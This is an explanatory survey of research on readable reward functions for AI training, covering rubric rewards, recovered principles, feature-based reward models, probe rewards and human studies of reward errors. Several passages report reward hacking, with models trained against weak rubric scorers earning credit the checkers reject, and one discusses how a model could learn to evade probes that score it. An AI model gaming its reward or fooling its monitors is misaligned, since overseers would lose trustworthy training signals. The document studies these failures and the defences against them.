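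They then penalised sycophancy in the reward. They also penalised "performative independence", which means moving away from the user's opinion to look impartial, so that a model could not avoid the first penalty by being contrary. To measure the result, they asked the trained models to rate texts from 1 to 5 after a user said she liked or disliked the text. The penalty substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. It also worked on arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions.

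Some of the gap remained even with the strongest penalty. Gaebler and colleagues blame this partly on the scorer, which sometimes gave the more sycophantic of two responses the lower sycophancy score.

They also tried fitting the weights under a rule that good behaviours can't have negative weights and bad behaviours can't have positive ones. The trained models behaved much as before. The rule would have automatically removed Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy, but it would also have hidden that Gemma's judgements favoured sycophancy, so I think developers should look at the unrestricted weights first.

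### Gender bias in the preference data

A rubric can also keep a bias out of the reward by having no criterion that could express that bias. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with job recommendations. Each case described a person and offered two jobs, one in an occupation where at least 90% of workers are women and one where at most 10% are. Only the name and pronouns changed, to make the person appear to be a woman or a man.

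The researchers deliberately corrupted the preference data by reversing each preference that went against the stereotype with probability $q$, which they raised in steps from 0 to 1. They fitted a rubric reward and several neural reward models to the corrupted data, then trained language models on the responses that each reward selected. As $q$ rose, the models trained with neural rewards recommended stereotypical jobs much more often. They also began to choose films by gender, although the training had covered only jobs. The models trained with rubric rewards changed little.

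The rubric's discrimination criterion measures how much a recommendation changes when the scorer removes clues to the person's gender, but not who benefits. A weight on it can therefore reward or punish unequal treatment in general, but can't favour sending women to one job and men to another. The bias could still have entered through other criteria that happened to correlate with stereotypical recommendations, but little of it did.

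The comparison was somewhat uneven because the neural models learned from 400 job comparisons, all open to corruption, while the rubric learned from 200 of these and uncorrupted rankings from the three other experiments. Part of the rubric's advantage may come from that cleaner data. Limiting the reward to listed criteria keeps it from learning unlisted prejudices, but also from learning unlisted values.

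### Recovering principles from preference data

Developers often have the preferences first and want to know what values they contain. In constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, a language model uses a list of written principles to judge responses. Inverse Constitutional AI works backwards from the judgements to a list of at most $n$ principles, called $c$:

$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{where } |c| \le n$$

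Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices that a language model $M$ makes when it follows the principles. Findeis and colleagues search for a good list in five steps:

1. A language model looks at each pair of responses and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering program groups principles that say nearly the same thing.
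3. The program keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, and the program counts how often it predicts the right choice, the wrong choice or neither.
5. The program keeps the principles with the most right predictions after subtracting the wrong ones.

A language model's choices already match most ordinary preferences without the principles, so it is hard to test whether the principles capture anything. Findeis and colleagues also tried a dataset with everyone's choices reversed. On pairs it had not seen, a model without principles matched 27% of the reversed choices. It matched 66% when given principles recovered from 65 other pairs. In a larger test with 324 pairs for each stage, the figures were 34% and 61%. Guessing would give 50%, so the principles contain information about the choices but leave many of them unexplained.

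The method can also expose habits that developers may not want to reward. The principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted about 57% of the choices to which it applied in two large datasets. In a third dataset, a principle favoring numbered lists predicted 73% of the choices to which it applied, but it applied to only 12% of the pairs. Findeis and colleagues warn that such principles may not be people's actual reasons for their choices. People don't usually set out to choose the wordier answer, and quite different sets of principles may fit the same choices equally well.

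*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, WIMHF, that finds the features before using data on which responses people chose. WIMHF converts each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes its input with a few active features at a time, learns 32 ways in which the responses in a dataset tend to differ. About four are active for a typical pair. A language model uses examples of each feature to write a short description, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a regression estimates how each feature affects a response's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

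This separates what a dataset can measure from what the people in it prefer. For example, a developer could find that the papers are in order in every recording before asking the household robot's owner for any comparisons.

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the readable features averaged 0.672 and a neural reward model 0.766. Averaged across datasets, the features achieved 67% of the neural model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, people had written explanations of their choices. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

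On LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the votes against refusals often favoured toxic content. After Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, a reward model's safety score on a standard benchmark rose by 37% with no loss of overall performance. They used the readable features to identify which data to correct, but the reward model they then trained was an ordinary neural one.

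*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) raises two objections to features of this kind. The autoencoder learns the features without regard to the reward, so some may have nothing to do with what people prefer, and each feature usually has the same weight for every prompt. A fixed weight fails when a feature's value depends on the context, as with the open window on hot and cold days. Movva and colleagues found such a difference between datasets, with Reddit users favouring informality and jokes that people in two other datasets disliked.

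### Letting people edit their own weights

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) lets people correct the features as they make choices. A language model first suggests reasons for choosing one option over another and condenses them into about ten dimensions, such as how emotionally deep a film is. After each choice, the program shows what it would infer, for example that the person loves emotional films. The person can confirm or remove the statement or, in another version of the interface, change "love" to one of four weaker or opposite answers.

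The program then looks for weights that fit her choices while staying close to her edits. In two experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films, restricting the model to the readable dimensions improved its predictions of new choices. Using people's edits improved the predictions further, and participants preferred the resulting profiles of themselves.

The user's edits count as evidence, so her later choices can outweigh them. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' formula, the edits have a fixed influence, while the influence of her choices grows with each new one. Letting the choices override the edits may be right if she was mistaken about herself, but wrong if the edits expressed how she wants to change.

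### Training hard against a rubric

Gaebler and colleagues had their models imitate the best of a few ready-made responses. For a harmful request, the pool held two existing responses, a softened version and a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own responses and learns from whatever scores well. These models could not earn a higher reward by inventing a response that fooled the scorer, but the researchers say that stronger optimisation might lead models to do so.

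Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak scorer (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to apply the rubrics. As a check, three leading models from different companies then applied the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected.

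| Scorer | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| Strong | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak scorer, the reward kept rising while the checkers' scores levelled off. The strong scorer made far fewer errors, but they were of the same kinds. It sometimes gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. It also credited points that a response implied but did not state, and accepted a related idea in place of the right one.

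A better scorer can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three checkers to compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong scorer. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole, without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

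The distribution of weight suggests a reason. About 90% of it was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, and under 9% on criteria that require it to be correct or to avoid something. The reward for a response is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if the scorer finds that criterion $k$ holds and 0 if not. Suppose a question about headaches has three criteria: "names common causes" with weight 5, "lists warning signs" with weight 4, and "gives a false dose" with weight −1. A short, correct answer that names the causes scores (5 + 0 + 1)/10 = 0.6. A long answer that covers both subjects and gives a dangerous dose scores (5 + 4 + 0)/10 = 0.9. A doctor reading the rubric might approve of every line and still be appalled by the answer it favours.

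Lists of what to include are easier to write than lists of everything that could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the weights and the decline in quality as a correlation, and they trained each version only once. Their checkers are also language models, which may miss the same problems as the scorers. But the result fits the general problem with incomplete readable rewards. Reading the listed criteria does not reveal which ones are missing, and training pushes the system towards whatever the list fails to penalise.

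Researchers have begun to look for remedies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a scorer to see when a model starts to exploit them, and they are testing an AI agent that looks for that moment in training logs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list but can't make up for criteria missing from the full rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing rubric defects before training starts.

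Developers could also add a criterion for overall quality, which would cover some of what the other criteria miss. But its score would be a single number with no explanation, so giving it more weight would make less of the reward human-readable.

### Whether the scorer reads a criterion as people do

A plain-language criterion affects the reward only through the scorer's interpretation of it. Mahmoud and colleagues gave several scorers the same criteria and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of three checkers. On medical answers, GPT-5 agreed with the majority 92.6% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 82.9% and Qwen3-30B-A3B 61.9%. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly gave credit in 37% of cases. Giving credit for partly met criteria was one of the most common errors in training, even though the instructions required every part of a criterion to be met.

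How well the recovered principles worked also depended on the model applying them. GPT-4o could follow principles that reversed people's usual preferences, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same list, did no better than guessing. Anthropic's Claude models followed them fairly well, with some loss. A list that reproduces people's choices with one scorer may therefore fail with another, even though the wording is identical.

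Consistent scores don't show that a scorer is measuring the intended quality. The first version of the sycophancy criterion could have given a response the same score every time while measuring praise rather than sycophancy. This kind of error is harder to notice in the experiments by Gaebler and colleagues because the same model, Gemma, both scored and ranked the responses. If Gemma misapplied a criterion, the error could affect both the scores and the ranking, and the fitted reward would look accurate.

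People don't fully agree on what criteria mean either. The checkers that Mahmoud and colleagues used matched human experts about as well as experts match one another on similar medical and professional rubrics. A vague criterion such as "shows appropriate empathy" may have no single correct reading.

Developers can narrow the gap by showing each criterion with example responses and their scores. The poem's author might discover, for instance, that the scorer counts any compliment as sycophancy. WIMHF checks its feature descriptions in a similar way. A language model uses only the description to judge which of two responses shows the feature more, and the method discards the description if these judgments don't match the feature's actual values.

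The examples need to include responses from the system after training. GPT-4o-mini's 82.9% agreement was measured on answers from a model that had not yet been trained against it as the scorer. By the end of that training, the checkers unanimously rejected 65% of the new medical credit GPT-4o-mini gave. A developer who had looked only at the earlier answers would have thought that the scorer understood the criteria much as she did.

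## Making a neural reward model explain its scores

A rubric can reward only what somebody has listed, and a neural network still has to apply its criteria. Developers can instead let a neural network score each response directly and then try to explain its scores. This keeps everything that the network has learned from people's comparisons, including values that nobody thought to write down. But the explanation is then separate from the reward, so anyone who uses it to change the reward needs to know whether it is true.

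### Saliency maps and the score display

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied tools for interpreting neural networks to learned rewards, which they believed no one had tried before. They expected an agent's goals to be easier to understand than its behaviour. For example, a visitor being driven to the airport knows where the car will end up even though she can't predict the turns.

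Their main tool was the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One method calculates, for each pixel, how much the reward would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Another blurs one patch of the image at a time and records the change in reward.

In their first test, an agent moved around a small grid and earned 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The goal was in either the top left or the bottom right corner. A network learned to predict the reward from two pictures, one from before each move and one from after it. The correct method needs both pictures, because the agent hides the goal when it stands on it. The saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut, giving 0 if it could see a goal in the second picture and 1 if it could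 not. To check, they made pictures that never occur in the game:

| Second picture | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | Negative |

An agent trained on this reward still found the goal, even in a grid with two goals, where the reward was about 0 on a goal and slightly lower everywhere else. But if the grid had contained an object that removed all the goals, the agent would have headed for that object. A household robot that learned that a desk is tidy when no papers are visible could make the same mistake by throwing a cloth over the papers.

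Michaud and colleagues also examined rewards for two Atari games. In Breakout, the reward depended mostly on the position of the ball, which is sensible. In Seaquest, it depended mostly on the score display. Breakout's display changes one step after the player earns a point, but Seaquest's changes immediately, so the Seaquest network could predict the reward from the change in digits. When the researchers removed the display, the Seaquest reward became much noisier, although an agent trained on the noisy reward still played about as well.

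Two of the three networks relied on accidental features even though they had learned from the true reward, without any human mistakes. The saliency maps showed the researchers where to look, but they had to guess what the network was calculating and test the guess with altered images. The maps also could not show whether a fault in the reward would change behaviour.

### Simplifying a reward before displaying it

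Some of what looks wrong in a reward is harmless, because potential shaping can change every number without changing which behaviour is best. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore search for the most readable reward $r'$ among all those equivalent to the learned reward $r$, and display that one:

$$r' = \arg\min_{\hat r \sim r} J(\hat r)$$

Here $\hat r \sim r$ means that the two rewards are equivalent, and $J$ measures how hard a reward is to read. In one version, two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping, and $J$ is the average size of the rewards, ignoring their signs. The search works as follows:

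1. A small neural network assigns a potential $\Phi(s)$ to each state.
2. The program adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the learned reward for each move in a sample.
3. It calculates the average size of the results. A low average usually means that most rewards are close to zero, so the reader has few numbers to consider.
4. It adjusts the potentials to lower the average, and repeats.

The program only needs the learned reward's outputs, so the reward can come from any kind of network.

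For the robot's trip from its dock to the study, the shaped rewards included a puzzling −29 for entering the hall. If all four moves count equally, the search produces the last column of this table:

| Move | Shaped reward | Plain reward | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | −2 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Dock to hall | −29 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to dock | 28 | 0 | −1.9 |
| Hall to study | 20 | 10 | 0 |

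The average size falls from 19.75 to 0.7, below the plain rewards' 2.5. The owner can now see that the robot loses by waiting and by turning back. But she might conclude that reaching the study is worth nothing, a mistake the plain rewards would not have caused. Jenner and Gleave accept that no single measure captures readability. They recommend using several and showing the user every result. Their second measure favours rewards that change little from one step to the next.

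They first took simple rewards in a 10 × 10 grid and disguised them with potential shaping, some of it random. The search reliably recovered something close to the original. It worked less well on learned rewards. With a reward learned from simulated comparisons, the goal stood out somewhat more after the search, but the result was still very noisy. A reward learned from demonstrations was even further from the true one. In mountain car, a standard task in which a car must climb a hill, the search made the learned rewards much simpler but again left some noise.

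Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise is probably real error in the learned reward, because the search gave clean results when they ran it on a disguised version of the true reward. A display that is still messy after the search is therefore a warning that the learned reward may be wrong. They also point out that equivalent rewards can differ in how easily an agent learns from them, so a trained agent may not behave as the displayed version suggests.

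### Reward models with named parts

A reward model for text has no short list of moves to display, but developers can design it to calculate several named scores and then combine them into a total.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a model of this kind called ArmoRM. It reads a prompt and a response and predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, smaller network reads only the prompt and gives each rating a weight. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. The reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

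$$R(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big[r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big]$$

where $r_i$ is a rating and $g_i$ is its weight. The subtraction is there because most of the ratings rose with verbosity. Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating no longer rose with verbosity in a reference dataset.

Suppose a response has a safety rating of 0.2 and a helpfulness rating of 0.9 after the correction. If the prompt is about mixing cleaning products, the weights might be 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness, which gives a reward of 0.41. If the prompt is a maths problem, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.9, and the same ratings give 0.83. Varying the weights by prompt avoids the problem that fixed weights have with the open window on hot and cold days. But a reviewer no longer has one list of weights to read, because a neural network produces a new list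 for every prompt.

ArmoRM did not lose accuracy. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The ordinary reward model that supplied its main network scored 83.6, and a model about 40 times larger scored 89.3. ArmoRM had also learned from eight datasets of ratings and ten of comparisons, so some of the improvement may come from the data rather than the named ratings.

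*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk et al., 2025) uses a similar design with ten concepts, including honesty, safety and readability. The design is called a concept bottleneck because the prediction has to pass through the concept scores. The model also estimates how uncertain each score is and uses these estimates to choose which labels to request next, such as whether response A or response B is more honest. It learned the concepts faster this way than when it requested labels at random, but it predicted overall preferences about equally well with both methods.

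Laguna and colleagues compared ways of choosing labels, so their results don't show how much accuracy a bottleneck loses compared with an ordinary reward model. The test also favoured the design, because GPT-4o supplied the concept labels and the researchers calculated the overall preferences as a weighted sum of the same ten concepts. Those concepts were therefore bound to be enough to predict the preferences, but real people may care about something else.

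Bottlenecks can also leak, meaning that a concept score can carry information its name does not cover. Suppose people prefer polite answers and politeness is not one of the listed concepts. Training the whole model to predict their choices favors slightly higher "readability" scores for polite answers. A reviewer who then lowered the weight on readability would also unknowingly reduce the reward for politeness.

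Both designs require somebody to choose the names in advance. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, let a network find the features first. They train a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations, the internal numbers it calculates while reading text. They take these activations from the middle of the network, at the end of each sentence, so that the features describe whole sentences more than single words. They then discard the second half of the language model and add up the features' strengths $z_i$, each multiplied by a learned weight $w_i$:

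$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The weights are learned from ordinary comparisons, so nobody has to rate responses for individual qualities such as honesty. GPT-4o then reads the passages that activate each feature and writes a description of it. One feature responded to ethical considerations such as privacy, and another to calculations and programming.

A developer can change what the model rewards by changing a feature's weight, which doesn't affect responses in which that feature is inactive. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of some safety features, scores on the safety data shifted as intended and other scores barely changed. They also report that the model outperformed conventional reward models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark.

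With an 8-billion-parameter language model, there are 65,536 features, and up to 192 are active for each response. The calculation from features to reward can be inspected in full, but most people would look only at the few largest terms. GPT-4o guessed the feature descriptions from examples, and a wrong description would mislead a reader in the same way as a faulty detector in a reward program.

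### Looking inside a finished model

Most reward models have no named parts, and some tools try to explain them as they are. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library based on the last step of the calculation. A typical reward model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, $h$, and multiplies it by a fixed list of weights, $w_r$. Each layer of the network adds something to $h$, so the reward splits exactly into one term for each component:

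$$r = w_r \cdot h + b = w_r \cdot h_0 + \sum_k w_r \cdot c_k + b$$

Here $h_0$ is the input to the first layer, $c_k$ is what component $k$ adds, and $b$ is a constant. The library can therefore report how much of the reward came from each component. It can also calculate what the reward would be if the network stopped after any layer. In one of the two reward models Nadaf tested, the reward gap between two responses typically reached half its final size only after about 90% of the layers.

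Although the terms add up to the reward, components with larger terms did not tend to have larger causal effects on it. Nadaf tested this for all 64 components in each model by replacing a component's output for the better response with its output for the worse one and measuring the change in the reward. He then compared the ranking of components by effect with their ranking by term size. The average correlation was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

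In one example, the last layer contributed the largest term, 5.6, but replacing it had almost no effect, while replacing part of the first layer changed the reward by 30. To see how this can happen, suppose an early component in the robot's reward model detects whether the papers are in order, and a later component turns this into a score. The early component adds nothing to the reward directly, so its term is 0, but without it the reward would not depend on the papers. Replacing a late component may do little if other components carry the same information.

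Nadaf ran this comparison on only three pairs of responses per model, so the exact correlations mean little. The test that measures causes takes about 30 minutes per pair. His library also includes quick checks for biases such as a preference for confident wording, but each uses only one to three examples, and he recommends that users write their own checks.

A simpler approach, used in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), is to pose a question that calls for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and find the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the reward model scores highest and lowest. Readers don't need to understand the network, and researchers don't have to guess in advance which answers might be interesting. The rankings differed starkly across ten reward models, even between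 models from the same developer, so a developer who has checked one model can't assume that the next will rank answers similarly. However, a model's scores for single words may not predict how it scores a page of medical advice.

### Explanations that survive an edit

A language model can also write the explanation. Given two responses and their rewards, it might propose that the reward model prefers answers with numbered steps. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test such proposals in two ways:

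- They add the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, and the reward should rise.
- They remove the behaviour from the higher-scoring response, and the reward should fall.

They used the results to train an explainer. It first learned from explanations written by GPT-4o, then from comparisons between proposals that had passed both tests and proposals that had not. They evaluated it on 300 new pairs of responses for each of three reward models, with three proposals for each pair. The table gives the share of proposals that passed both tests, using the best explainer for each reward model:

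| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainer before training on test results | Explainer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 36% | 32% | 48% |
| RM-Mistral | 38% | 36% | 45% |
| Skywork | 35% | 27% | 41% |

Training on the tests clearly helped, but even in the best case more than half of the proposals failed at least one test. A reviewer who read all three explanations for a pair could expect only one or two to pass, and could not tell which from reading them. If she retrained the reward model to remove every behaviour they named, she would spend much of her effort on behaviours that might not affect the reward.

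An explanation can seem better than it is if it accurately predicts which response the reward model scores higher. In the best case, another language model given only one proposed behaviour picked the higher-scoring response 92% of the time. But if the reward model scores correct answers higher, and correct answers in the dataset also tend to be more detailed, "gives more detail" will predict the higher-scoring response well even if adding detail to a wrong answer would not raise its reward.

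The test is also easy to pass, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. In one example from He and colleagues, removing an offer to be more precise lowered a reward from 4.63 to 4.31. An edit can also change more than the quality being tested. A user had asked why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer stated that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly". To test whether the reward model gave higher rewards to direct answers, the editing model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the beginning. The reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the new sentence was correct as well as direct, so either quality could explain the increase.

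An explanation can fail the test and still be true, because the editing model may have made a poor edit. In a separate check, language models gave the edits average scores above 9 out of 10, but one of these judges was the model that had made the edits.

The explanations are more useful as hypotheses to test. He and colleagues collected proposals from cases where RM-Mistral disagreed with people, kept those that passed both tests, and grouped them into six suspected biases, including padding and repeating the user's own details back to them. They added these features to worse responses and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better ones. Its score on a test of resistance to misleading features rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary comparison data raised it to 76.2, so targeting the biases accounted for about 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained.

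### Training on what a probe reads

All these methods use a network's internal numbers to explain a reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use them as the reward. A language model's activations often contain information that the model doesn't express well in words, such as how likely a claim is to be true. A probe is a small network that learns to extract one such piece of information. Prasad and colleagues used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims:

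1. One probe finds factual claims in Gemma's text, and another estimates how likely each is to be false.
2. If a claim looks false, Gemma decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes the change.
3. A third probe estimates whether a retraction deals with the problem, and a fourth does the same for corrections.
4. The reward is the relevant probe's estimate multiplied by scores for clarity and relevance, which the original Gemma provides.

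The probes were trained on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. Using Gemini for the first 300 training steps would have cost an estimated $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

The whole system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from Gemma becoming more accurate by itself, 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of its text more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without the inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not learned to say less.

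Goodhart's law also applies to probes. If the probe read the activations of the model being trained, that model could learn to change its activations while still making false claims. Prasad and colleagues therefore run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it reads the trained model's text. The trained model can then raise its reward only by changing what it writes, and the scores for clarity and relevance discourage strange text that might confuse the probe.

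Gemma does not seem to have learned to fool the probes during its 360 training steps. The share of corrections that Gemini judged successful kept rising, which would be unlikely if Gemma had learned to fool the probes. The probes were also equally good at picking the best of 32 attempts using either the original or the trained model's activations. But Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final verdicts, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could have gone unnoticed. Prasad and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand, and they acknowledge that longer training might still teach a model to evade its probes.

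Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some probes for inspection only. The training never directly rewarded Gemma for satisfying the two probes that find false claims. After training, 85% of the claims these probes flagged when the system inserted corrections were false, but the probes found only 56% of all false claims. A separate probe also protects less if it was trained on the same labels as the reward probes, because text that fools one may fool the other.

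## Whether people catch errors in a readable reward function

Even an accurate explanation of a reward function helps people correct it only if they notice what is wrong. Researchers have mostly studied this indirectly, by asking people to understand, write, choose or adjust reward functions that they can read in full.

### Understanding a displayed reward

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, divided explanations of a robot's reward function into two groups. A robot can display its features and weights, either in full, as a selection of the most important ones, or as broader concepts that each combine several features. It can also show behaviour, such as the best and worst things it could do under that reward. They proposed four tests of whether a person has understood:

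- She describes in her own words what matters to the robot.
- She picks the relevant features from a list and weights them.
- She picks the best of several recorded runs.
- She demonstrates the behaviour that she thinks would earn the most reward.

The first two tests compare a person's account of the reward with the actual reward, counting both the features and their order of importance. Suppose a robot's reward puts papers first, plants second and tidiness third, but its owner thinks the order is papers, tidiness and quiet. The two lists share two features and one ranking (papers above tidiness), out of four features and five rankings that appear in either. The owner's score is 3/9, or 0.33.

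In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah found that displaying the reward directly worked well however many features it had, and that explaining it with broader concepts worked second best. They had expected people to learn simple rewards best from the features and complicated ones best from behaviour. People understood rewards with more features less well and found them more mentally demanding, but broader concepts reduced the mental effort when the reward was complicated.

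*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested two kinds of explanation with 124 non-experts, using an agent in a simple strategy game. One was a saliency map of what the agent attended to, and the other was a set of bars showing how much reward of each type it expected. People understood the agent significantly better only when they saw both explanations together.

These experiments measured whether people knew what the reward was, which is easier than judging whether it is right.

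### Four numbers that experts got wrong

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a reward function with only four numbers to set. An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to keep it from being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. A correct reward simply pays 1 for every step without hunger, but one participant chose the numbers in the last column:

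| State | Correct reward | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Her numbers seem reasonable one at a time, since the best state has the highest reward and the worst state has the lowest. But an agent that maximises total reward stays at the water and drinks forever.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent is lucky enough to reach it without becoming thirsty. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way, about 10 while it eats, and −9 on the thirsty walk back. The total is about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Staying at the water earns 0.3 per step, or about 0.17 if the agent is thirsty a tenth of the time.

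Of the 30 participants, 25 submitted a reward that worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners. Only 14 submitted one that worked for every placement, so the other 16 (53%) failed to express the task. Most participants (83%) said at some point that they set the numbers by how good each state was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Even rewards that worked were often fitted too closely to one learning algorithm. Among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy placements, 15 had rejected an earlier reward that did much better than their final one with another standard algorithm.

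The participants wrote the rewards themselves, and a reviewer might be more critical of someone else's numbers. But a reviewer would also see a list of states with a number beside each, and it would be natural to judge them one at a time.

### Choosing and adjusting rewards

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used the same game to study people who choose between finished rewards. Eleven practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs, with videos. They then repeatedly chose which of two reward functions matched the expert's preferences better. Each participant did this with three kinds of help:

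| What participants saw | Chose the reward that trained better agents |
|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 65% |
| The functions and an alignment score for each | 93% |
| The functions, the scores and a chart of the rankings | 95% |

When participants saw only the reward functions, 55% did no better than guessing. Even a participant who chose correctly every time complained that it was very hard to look at a reward function and guess what would happen.

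The alignment score measures how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. If $P$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $Q$ pairs are in opposite orders, and there are no ties, the score is

$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

For example, a car's reward might be 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving in a way that crashes 10% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Most people would rank it below. These four options form six pairs, and the reward ranks the other five pairs as most people would, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six, but a reader who saw only the −50 might think the reward was cautious.

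Potential shaping doesn't affect the score if all runs start from the same state, so harmless oddities such as the −29 for entering the hall would not lower it. But the score covers only behaviours that somebody has ranked. The participants could also succeed by picking the higher score without reading either function, so the improvement shows that the score was useful but doesn't show that people got better at reading rewards.

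In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft. All of them could see 15 pairs of clips, which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and the total reward that their current weights gave each clip. Six participants also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six participants' final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five participants' weights.

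The groups were tiny and the results varied widely within them, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The 20% is still striking, because these participants could read every weight and check it against the expert's choices. They changed the weights 50 times on average, compared with 44 in the other group.

### Transparent models and unusual apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on whether people notice a readable model's mistakes. The four experiments had 3,800 participants in total and used apartment prices. In the first, participants guessed what price a model would predict for a New York apartment, saw its prediction and then made their own estimate. Some participants saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of two or eight features, and others saw only its predictions.

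People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed the model no more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where following it would have made them more accurate.

The end of the experiment tested whether participants would correct a mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see this number corrected the prediction less than those who could not. The second experiment repeated the first with lower prices and had the same result.

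In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note about an apartment's unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people had overlooked the odd apartment because the formula gave them too much to look at.

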